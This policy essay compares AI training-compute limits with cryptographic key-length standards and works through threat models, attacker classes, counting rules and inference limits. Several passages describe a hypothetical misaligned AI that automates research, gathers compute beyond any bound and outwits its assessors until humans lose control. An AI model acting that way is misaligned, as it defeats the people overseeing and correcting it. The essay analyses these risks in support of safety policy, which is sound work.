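A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve systems, the two main asymmetric families, with relatively few resources, so agencies have to replace these algorithms instead of lengthening their keys. Symmetric systems are much less vulnerable, and Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, confirms that those with at least 128 bits of security remain approved.

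*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) is NIST's draft plan for the change. Its table of signature algorithms, which the energy standards body NAESB reproduces, changes two of the dates from the 2020 edition. That edition approved 3,072-bit RSA with no end date, and the new plan would disallow it after 2035. 2,048-bit RSA, which has 112 bits of security, was due to end in 2030, but agencies could now use it as a deprecated algorithm until 2035. This spares them from moving to longer RSA keys only to abandon RSA a few years later.

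The White House has since set earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems. Executive Order 14412, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires guidance that makes agencies switch these systems to post-quantum algorithms, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The deadline is the end of 2030 for establishing keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gives agencies until 2035 to switch the remaining systems. Vought tells agencies to align their plans with NIST's transition report or its successor, although NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the report as a draft in August 2026.

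Vought also says nobody is yet known to have built a quantum computer capable of these attacks, though one may appear in the coming decade. Moody and colleagues explain that agencies can't wait for it, because an adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once the machine exists. New algorithms have also historically taken 10 to 20 years to go from a published standard to full use. If the switch takes ten years and the data must stay secret for another ten, an agency has to start 20 years before the machine exists.

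To make later revisions easier, Vought tells agencies to design systems that let them change algorithms with little disruption. For example, a system should store its choice of algorithm in a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new software version.

### A floor for keys and a ceiling for compute

A recommended key length is a minimum, and in symmetric systems cryptographers can respond to uncertainty by choosing a longer key. Blaze and colleagues note that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key. A compute limit, by contrast, is a maximum, so developers who obey it give up whatever a larger model could have done, and they give up more each time the safety margin increases.

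Disagreement matters less when the recommendation is a minimum, as with key lengths, than when it is a maximum, as with compute caps. For protection until about 2016, Blaze and colleagues recommended 90 bits, while Lenstra and Verheul's table gives 83. An attack on the longer key takes 128 times as much work, but anyone unsure whom to believe could use a 128-bit key and satisfy both recommendations. Aguirre's cap and the one in the MIRI draft treaty differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits, and a developer can satisfy both only by obeying the lower one.

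Cryptographers can use safety margins that would be far too large for a compute limit. A 128-bit key is 38 bits longer than Lenstra and Verheul's figure for 2026, which multiplies the number of possible keys by about 270 billion. Dividing Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP by the same factor would leave about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single A100 chip could perform in 12 seconds.

Longer keys slow down computation in asymmetric systems. Lenstra finds much less agreement about which key lengths are safe for these systems than for symmetric ones, and he doubts that vendors always have enough business incentive to follow the standards. Post-quantum signatures can also be much larger. Regenscheid's slides list one at 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for 3,072-bit RSA. These drawbacks are small compared with giving up a more capable AI model, so a compute limit would probably meet far more resistance.

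Export controls have also set ceilings on key length, such as the 40-bit limit. Lenstra and Verheul describe later limits under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of sensitive technology. Companies that obeyed these limits sold weak products abroad. Two French students recovered a 40-bit key from Netscape's software in a few days, using idle computers at their school. Web servers sold internationally were still using 512-bit RSA keys in August 1999, when scientists broke one. Lenstra and Verheul's table suggests that this length had been inadequate since 1990.

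*On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) uses export-grade encryption to illustrate how a technical parameter can affect society in ways outsiders struggle to see. A legal cap on compute would be closer in form to the export limits on encryption than to NIST's guidance, because it would hold a technology below a certain strength and burden whoever obeyed it.

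### What cryptographers can calculate

Blaze and colleagues estimated the cost of breaking DES by brute force from only the number of keys and the speed and price of a chip. Everyone agrees that the attack succeeds when the attacker has the key. Researchers can also test the estimate safely on short keys before relying on it for long ones.

Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI, because no formula converts training compute into the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to evade human control. Testing small models is also a less reliable guide to what large models can do than breaking short keys is to how hard long keys are to break. Building a large model to test it could itself cause the harm.

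Cryptographers' estimates also have a weakness, because they measure only the computation needed for the best known attack. Judson and Feigenbaum point out that practical encryption relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard but have not proved to be hard. A new method of attack can therefore make an estimate wrong, as happened with SHA-1. Even then, cryptographers can often work out how many steps the new method takes and revise the estimate.

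People setting compute limits might start, as Lenstra and Verheul did, from something that has already proved acceptable. Scher and colleagues did roughly this when they set their limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. But Lenstra could estimate the cost of breaking DES in 1982, about 40 million dollar-days, and work out which key would cost as much to break in a later year. No one can tell from DeepSeek-V3's record whether the danger begins at three times its compute or a thousand times.

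## Stating the threat model behind a limit

Whoever sets a compute limit can specify which danger it is meant to prevent, even without knowing how much compute makes an AI system dangerous. If they don't specify the danger, nobody else can tell whether a new test result or a more efficient training method is a reason to change the number. Blaze and colleagues gave each of their code-breakers a budget before they recommended a key length. People setting a compute limit need to describe their adversaries just as closely, although one of those adversaries may be the AI system itself.

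### What the authors have to specify

A usable threat model for a compute limit covers seven points:

- The harm and its size. "Biological risk" is only a topic, but experts can estimate the odds of an attack that kills more than 50 people.
- The actor, including how many people take part and how they organise themselves.
- The actor's money and compute, for training a model further as well as for running it.
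- Access. Someone who holds a model's weights, the parameter values that training produced, can retrain it and remove its safeguards. Someone who only sends requests to a company's service can't, and the company can monitor them and cut them off.
- The actor's skill, and the methods the authors assume the actor knows.
- The time available.
- The probability of failure that the authors will tolerate, since any limit leaves some risk.

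Much of this list has precedents. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers, with money, for example, running from under $1,000 to over $10 million and time from under a day to more than six months. Because the attributes vary separately, an evaluator can describe a small cell of extremists with little money but deep knowledge and plenty of time, a combination that a label such as "low-resource actor" would hide.

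Zhang also collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies. One of the more precise, from the start-up Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate spending three months and $1 million on compute. Other developers wrote of "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Two laboratories can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. The number of attempts in a test also depends on the attacker, because a model that needs a hundred tries to produce one working answer may be useful to someone with months to spare but not to someone with a day.

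Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework whose developer chose which dangers to track before writing the threat models. An organisation that sets a compute limit could make the same mistake, because if it chooses the number first, it can usually find an attacker to suit it.

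Zhang leaves the question of acceptable risk to later work, but other industries have answered it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a US aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach that total. For AI, they break risk into four factors:

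expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

People setting a limit can work backwards from the risk they will tolerate. If they expect ten groups to make one attempt each per year, and will accept one success per century, then each attempt must have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

Aviation regulators can check such a figure against decades of flights and well-understood failures. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that AI has no comparable record, which makes risk very hard to estimate reliably. For now, the probabilities in an AI threat model would come mostly from expert judgement. Writing them down still helps, because critics can then dispute a particular estimate.

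### RAND's five classes of attacker

The American research organisation RAND (2024) gives a precise example of such a description in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how developers can prevent the theft of their models. The report defines five classes of attacker by their "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes to study the theft of research secrets.

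| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Training compute the budget could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
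| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only insiders have access | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

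RAND did not define its attackers by compute, so the last column converts each maximum budget into FLOP at the rental price that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. The conversion ignores staff and failed runs, so it is only a rough guide. By this estimate, a crime syndicate's budget would pay for a training run above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft treaty, and the largest state operation could afford one above Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Either might still be unable to get the chips or the expertise.

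These definitions are useful because readers can dispute them. Someone who thinks a syndicate would spend $5 million can use that figure instead and see how the conclusions change. RAND also matched each class to a security level, a set of measures that would probably stop an attacker of that class. RAND makes a weaker claim for the highest level, describing a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks. No one has produced a similar set of compute limits matched to adversaries.

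A single scale loses some detail. OC3 groups a disgruntled senior researcher, who has little money but excellent access, with a criminal gang that has money but no access. Zhang's separate attributes would distinguish them. Budgets can also make states look weaker than they are. RAND explains that a state that has already developed its tools pays far less for each new attack than an outsider would, and that most of the advanced attacks known to its national security interviewees never became public.

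### Four adversaries and the compute they need

A small group that wants to misuse a model seldom has to train one from scratch. The relevant quantities are the training compute behind the best model it can obtain and the compute it needs to adapt that model. At Heim and Koessler's price, $50,000 buys about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than ten times what DeepSeek probably used to post-train V3, yet it falls below every safety limit proposed so far. A limit therefore does little to restrain the group itself, and protects people only by stopping a developer from building or releasing the model.

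There is some evidence of how much compute this threat requires. Zhang reports that OpenAI compared several models on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Its downloadable gpt-oss-120B scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did about as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly less than gpt-oss-120B, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow both. Zhang also describes a trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so these results don't show that such models are dangerous, but they suggest that a limit meant to stop this kind of misuse might have to be fairly low. Specialised biological models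 would need a lower limit still, and the revoked US order set a lower threshold for them.

A state that steals a model's weights pays for inference but not for training. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. At half a cent per thousand, the $10 million budget of an OC4 attacker would pay for two trillion tokens. Inference also takes less hardware. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), while a few can run it.

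A training limit helps against theft only by ensuring that there is no dangerous model to steal. If a dangerous model exists, preventing its theft depends on security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings that could protect a model even from the most capable states, but with limited connectivity and fixed software.

Stolen research methods can also undermine a limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a pace of algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that pace, a state whose stolen methods were two years ahead of the published ones could get the same result with an eighth of the compute, and a limit based on published methods would be eight times too high for that state.

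The trained system may be the adversary. Scher and colleagues fear this most, because developers do not write an AI system's goals by hand, and nobody can tell from its parameters how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Training compute is a rough guide to how capable the system will be. Once the system exists, inference compute also matters, because it determines how many copies can run and for how long. A training limit is most useful against this adversary because it can keep developers from building a system that someone would then have to control.

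The fourth adversary is a developer or state that exceeds the limit, perhaps because it profits from larger models. The relevant quantity is the compute it can gather without inspectors noticing, multiplied by the time it has and the efficiency of its methods. This calculation is the closest to the one Blaze and colleagues made for key lengths, because chips have a known speed and the assessors only need to know how many are missing.

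The limit only defines what counts as a violation, so governments still have to detect violations and respond to them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. Barnett expects states to resist inspections of military data centres in particular. As some precedent for overcoming this resistance, he mentions the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

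### Barnett's definition of dangerous systems

A threat model that covers only systems able to cause a catastrophe themselves could allow others that lead to one. Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must, and he defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly for this purpose. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

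- It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
- It can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm directly.
- Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm directly.
- Someone could modify it so that it helps to develop such a system.

He includes systems that might help build a dangerous successor. An AI that can do AI research could find more efficient training methods without a large training run that inspectors could notice. Each improvement would lower the compute needed to train the next model, until a dangerous one could fit under the limit.

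Barnett includes systems that someone could modify because a trained model is very hard to withdraw. Training a large model involves many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. A model that is harmless today could therefore remain available to anyone who later learns how to make it dangerous.

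The definition strongly affects the limit, which must be below the compute needed for the weakest system that meets any of the conditions. A model that speeds up research, or that becomes dangerous only after some modification, could require much less compute than one that is dangerous as it stands.

Barnett doesn't say how much a system must help for the word "substantially" to apply, though. Even a coding assistant that saves researchers an hour a day helps them build the next model. He assumes that existing systems fall outside the definition, since his plan would let people keep using them, but he admits that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Anyone setting a limit would have to add a measurable level of help, such as the share of a research project that the system can complete without people.

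### Two sample statements

The table sets out two complete threat models, one for misuse by a small group and the other for a misaligned system (a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend). The figures are only illustrations.

| Element | Misuse by a small group | Misaligned system that can automate AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A biological attack that kills more than 50 people | Permanent loss of human control over AI, including through a successor that the system builds |
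| Actor | Five biology graduates with no weapons experience | The system and all its copies |
| Money and compute | $50,000, enough for about 7 × 10²² FLOP | All the chips in its developer's data centres, plus anything it can acquire; no reliable upper bound |
| Access | Downloaded weights, with the safeguards removed | Its own weights and its developer's code and research, before any release |
| Skill and methods | Can fine-tune a model with any method published within a year of its release | At least equal to the developer's research staff; may discover unknown methods |
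| Time | One year | From the middle of training onwards, with no end date |
| Tolerated failure | One success per century from ten attempts a year, or 1 in 1,000 per attempt | A 1 in 10,000 chance that any run within the limit produces a system that causes the harm |

To see how these statements affect the limit, suppose that experts gave both threats the same odds: a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm with a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP, 1 in 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1 in 100 at 10²⁶. For misuse, this is the chance that one group succeeds in an attempt. For the misaligned system, it is the chance that training runs of that size lead to a loss of control. The misuse statement then gives a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the misalignment statement gives 10²⁴. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the difference in tolerated risk.

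The limits also apply to different models. The group in the first statement needs the weights, so that limit has to cover only models that a developer releases for download, provided the developer can prevent theft. A developer that offers a model only as a hosted service can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, which might justify a higher limit for that model, or none. The second limit has to cover every training run, including those for models that a company uses only internally.

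Changing a single entry can change the limit considerably. Under the misuse statement, the group can use methods published up to a year after the model's release. If the experts ignored those methods when estimating the odds, and the methods turned out to improve the model as much as five times the training compute would, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers can also gather evidence about the first threat, misuse, more safely. They can train a model, keep it secure, give novices supervised access and measure how much it helps them before deciding whether to release the weights. A reporting threshold with a decision about release might therefore be enough for misuse. However, the machine-learning professor David Krueger, quoted by Zhang, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.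 That month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

The danger from a misaligned system starts inside the developer's own data centre, before any decision about release, so this threat calls for a safety limit on training. A maintainer who is also worried about a threat that starts at release would have to publish separate limits for training and release, or apply the lower one to both.

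### An adversary cleverer than its assessors

Critics could object that the second statement isn't a threat model, because it sets no upper limit on the attacker's budget. Blaze and colleagues could estimate what an intelligence agency would achieve with its budget. But an AI system better at research than its assessors might raise its own money, take over more computers or use an attack that none of them had considered. Any budget the assessors wrote down would reflect only what they could imagine. Assessors already have this problem with human attackers. RAND gives many examples of states developing new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

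A training limit applies before anyone has trained a system that could outwit people. It restricts the developer, whose chips and electricity others can count. If governments stopped development early enough, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would face only human opponents, whose resources they could estimate by ordinary methods.

This answers the objection as long as the limit is below the danger point. Assessors no longer have to predict what a superior adversary would do, but they must still estimate how much compute it takes to create one. Barnett concedes that governments may recognise the critical point only after passing it, so he advises them to act early and choose conservatively.

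Even a conservative limit may become too high over time. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A tenfold safety margin would be gone in about two years at the slowest rate and in less than seven months at the fastest. Developers can also make some existing models more capable without adding training compute, by letting them run for longer on each task.

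## What the limit measures in training and in use

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is ambiguous until its maintainer specifies which operations count towards it. Developers build a model in several stages, often with help from other models, so two careful counts for the same model can differ almost eightfold. A training count also excludes the computation a finished model does in use, and users can get better results by letting the model work longer on a problem.

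### What could go into a training count

Everyone who counts training compute includes pre-training. The disagreements are about everything else.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, and the computer then scores them and adjusts the parameters. Generating attempts involves the same calculation as ordinary use, so someone has to decide whether it counts as training. Fine-tuning on selected examples usually takes less compute, but a dozen companies may each fine-tune the same model after its release.

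Developers also use models to generate training material, called synthetic data, for other models. They may throw most of it away and train on the best. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can be far more capable than its own training run would suggest, because it also benefits from the teacher's training.

The total also depends on whether abandoned experiments count and on how many bits the chips use for each number, which can be 32, 16 or 8. Using fewer bits makes each operation less precise but faster. A modern AI chip can perform roughly twice as many operations per second with 8 bits as with 16.

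### Four ways to count

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. Researchers had derived scaling laws from pre-training compute and had no comparable evidence linking a cumulative total to capability. Heim and Koessler also thought the compute used after pre-training was too small to matter. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model at 200%. Finally, if fine-tuning counted, companies would have to measure a model's compute again every time they fine-tuned it.

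The argument for ignoring post-training because it uses little compute has weakened. Heim later worked on *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. It cites an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The figures given earlier imply about 18%, since 3.3 × 10²⁴ of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP went into V3, the model it was built on. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. They now want regulators to count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, unless a specific exclusion applies. A rule that counted only pre-training would also give developers a reason to shift compute into reinforcement learning.

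EU law counts training compute cumulatively. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the AI Act, covers any work meant to make a model more capable before its release. Its examples include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data as well as pre-training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines turned this into more detailed rules. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges two models, the compute used to train both counts.

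Developers can leave publicly available synthetic data out of the count, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. They can also leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching people something. Compute for training a distillation teacher doesn't count, and neither does compute for a reward model, which scores attempts during reinforcement learning. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format.

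The European Commission has also dealt with Heim and Koessler's worry about repeated fine-tuning. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the finished output if its result had been different. If one of those computations came from another AI model, he counts that model's training too, and keeps going back until he reaches a point where a person significantly changed the material. The whole training run of a teacher model therefore counts towards its student. Trial models don't count if a person discarded them. But if software picked the best of ten trials, its choice depended on all ten, so by the same logic all ten would count.

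Aguirre's way of counting compute is thorough but hard to apply. Public websites contain a lot of text written by AI, and a developer who trains on it usually can't tell which model wrote what. Aguirre wants people to assume a connection between models unless they have a clear reason not to, which could add the compute used to train many unknown models to the total.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues limit the compute used in each training run rather than the total used over a model's history. The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, including reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and large automated searches for the best training settings. Developers count the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

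Suppose we convert between formats in proportion to the number of bits, as Scher and colleagues do when they rate chips. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations is equivalent to 5 × 10²³ 16-bit operations, but it counts as 10²⁴ because the higher figure applies. A run of 10²⁴ 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10²⁴. Using fewer than 16 bits therefore doesn't lower a run's count, but using more raises it. Under the Commission's rule, both runs count as 10²⁴.

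A limit on each run also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller runs. The draft bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, but a developer could propose ten in a row at 9 × 10²². Inspectors have to approve every run above 10²², so they could refuse if they noticed the pattern.

### One model, three totals

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then spends 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. It spends another 1 × 10²⁴ generating private synthetic data. It also distils knowledge from a teacher that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The three cumulative totals are:

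- pre-training only: 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- EU rule: (8 + 2 + 1) × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Aguirre's rule: (8 + 2 + 1 + 50) × 10²⁴ = 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Item | Heim and Koessler | European Commission | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts as a run; over the 10²⁴ limit |
| Reinforcement learning | Left out | Counts | Counts | Counts as a run; over the 10²³ limit |
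| Private synthetic data | Left out | Counts, with rejected samples | Counts | No explicit rule |
| Teacher's training | Left out | Left out | Counts | Counts as its own run; over the 10²⁴ limit |
| Abandoned experiments | Left out | Left out | Left out if a person discarded them | Large automated searches count |
| Number formats | All operations equal | All operations equal | No rule | 16-bit equivalent or actual number, whichever is higher |
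| Total | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | No single total |

The model is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only pre-training counts, but 10% above it under the rule the EU uses. If the developer published its synthetic data, 10²⁴ FLOP would drop out of the count. The total would then be exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the law applies only above that figure.

The European Commission's permitted error of 30%, measured against the reported figure, could have the same effect. A developer whose true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵ could report 8.5 × 10²⁴ and stay within the permitted error. With a reporting threshold, this would at worst let one developer avoid some duties, but with a safety limit it could result in a model 30% larger than anyone intended, so the safety margin has to account for it.

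Whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model matters most when large models exist before the limit does. Suppose governments adopt a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP when developers already have a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can keep distilling that model into new ones under the cap unless its training compute counts toward each new model's total.

Counting the teacher's compute, though, makes the total a poor guide to what the student can do. A tiny phone model distilled from the same teacher would also come to more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however weak it was. Aguirre's count works better for stopping people from building on powerful models than for measuring how capable the resulting model is.

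A maintainer has to estimate where the danger begins using the same counting rule it chooses for the limit. Suppose researchers found a dangerous capability in the student model and recorded its compute as 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only pre-training. A limit set at that figure would be 7.6 times too strict for models built this way if regulators counted compute by Aguirre's rule, and about 1.4 times too strict if they used the EU's.

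### Three measures of compute in use

At two operations per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token. An H100 chip running at full speed could do the computation for a 1,000-token answer in less than a tenth of a second. Hard problems can take vastly more compute. A limit on inference could apply to any of three quantities.

**Compute per task** is all the compute a model uses on one problem, including failed attempts. It matters most for a small group or a state that wants one dangerous result, such as a way into a particular computer network. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used up to 10²² FLOP on a single puzzle. At that rate, 330 puzzles would take as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3.

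**The speed of one system** is the compute per second that goes into a single connected piece of work. It matters most for a misaligned system, because people have less time to notice and stop a system that plans and acts much faster than they do. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies here. Scher and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the cap corresponds to:

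10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, a developer would need about 253,000 of them to carry out 10²⁰ operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, about 51,000 chips at peak speed would be enough. A speed cap therefore has to specify the number format and whether it applies to the chips' peak speed or their actual speed.

**Total compute across all copies** determines how much work a model can do overall. It matters most if AI systems start to automate AI research, or if someone uses thousands of copies to attack many targets at once. A developer could keep each copy well below a speed cap and still get an enormous amount of work done by running many copies.

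Aguirre's definitions leave some doubt about what counts as one system. In Keep the Future Human, he measures the compute that goes into the next output and divides it by the time since the last one. For a single network running steadily, he approximates this rate by the speed of the whole cluster. But a cluster might be answering a million unrelated questions, with no answer depending on another. Under his method of tracing causes, the copies of the model answering those questions would be separate systems, unless they read and built on each other's work.

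Whether a limit counts copies of a model together or separately makes a large difference. By Aguirre's earlier estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to work at human speed, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s could run 10,000 to 100,000 copies. A maintainer worried about automated research would want to count the copies together, while one worried about a single very fast system might not.

### Exchanging training for inference

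The simplest way to get more from a finished model is to let it try again. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a piece of software in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model may repeat the same mistake and the user has to recognise the successful attempt. Recognising it is easy when a program either breaks into a test machine or doesn't, but very hard for a proposed biological weapon, where checking one answer could take months in a laboratory. Extra attempts with the same model are therefore likely to raise the danger from cyberattacks more than from biological attacks. Other methods, such as longer reasoning, don't require the user to check every attempt.

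In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) writes that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer, make repeated attempts or work with other models. He offers this as a possibility, not a measured exchange rate between training and inference compute, and the rate would differ from task to task. He also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference compute, which is the only one that needs no extra training compute.

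Attackers and companies face different incentives here. Take Ansari's two models, and suppose that the smaller one needs an extra 10²⁰ FLOP per task to match the larger one. Training the smaller model saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extra inference uses up the saving after:

9.9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 990,000 tasks

Training the larger model would save compute for a company that handles millions of requests a day, but not for an attacker with one target. An H100 running at peak speed would take 28 hours to perform the extra 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $50 at the rental price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed. Even at a tenth of peak speed, the cost would be only about $500. A model's performance in ordinary commercial use can therefore be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get out of it.

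A training limit based on single-pass tests could be far too high for such an attacker (100 times too high in Ansari's example). To avoid this, testers would have to give the model as much inference compute as the attacker has in the threat model. They could run the same dangerous task at one, ten, 100 and 1,000 times the normal budget and record how the success rate changes. If it levels off early, the training limit can stay near the single-pass estimate. If it is still rising at the attacker's largest budget, the maintainer has to lower the training limit or find a way to restrict inference.

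Developers can also use inference to produce training data. They let a model make many attempts at a problem, then train it on the successful ones so that it is more likely to succeed first time. The EU count includes the compute used for this, including the failed attempts, if the data stays private, but a count of pre-training alone leaves it out.

### Why the law stops at training

No threshold in the laws described earlier depends on how much compute a model uses after release. Under Recital 111, the cumulative count includes only compute used before deployment. Ansari finds that the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach also do not address compute used after release. The US order did require companies to report large computing clusters, which Heim and Koessler point out can be used for inference as well as training, but it did not restrict how companies used them.

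Some rules still cover the use of models. The EU, for example, requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. But a developer doesn't cross any compute threshold by letting its model use a thousand times more compute on each task.

Lawmakers had some reason to focus on training, because it used to be the main source of capability and only a few companies could afford the largest runs. Inference is much harder to oversee. According to Ansari, a cloud company that rents out a training cluster has one large customer to identify, while an AI service handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Inspecting those requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy.

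He rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. The ratings describe whether the technology exists, not whether it would be good enough for a regulator. They come mainly from one researcher's reading of evidence from four companies. A second person rated seven of the 20, giving five the same rating and placing the other two one step further from readiness. One of those two was chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

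The results are encouraging only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. For instance, a provider could cap the compute each account can use on a task, but a patient attacker could spread the work over many accounts. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself. His ratings don't cover models that people download and run on their own hardware. Controls on the hosting platform may remain in place even if an attacker fine-tunes away the safeguards inside a model.

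An inference limit could help with models that companies offer as a service. If anyone can download a model or a state can steal it, protection depends almost entirely on the training limit, and whoever sets that limit has to assume that the attacker will use a lot of inference compute.

### How others could check a count

EU and US compute rules have relied on developers' self-reported figures. Ansari found in his earlier study of hardware that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures.

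Developers' own records are the easiest place to start. Erben and colleagues want companies to report two estimates of compute, one based on the model's design and one based on the hardware. The hardware estimate depends partly on utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reached.

Suppose a developer reports a training compute of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from the design of its model. If it used 5,000 H100s for 50 days at 40% utilisation, the hardware estimate is about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close enough. If records show that the same chips ran for 80 days, the estimate rises to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has to explain the other 30 days. It may have restarted training after a fault, or left a long stretch of reinforcement learning out of its reported figure.

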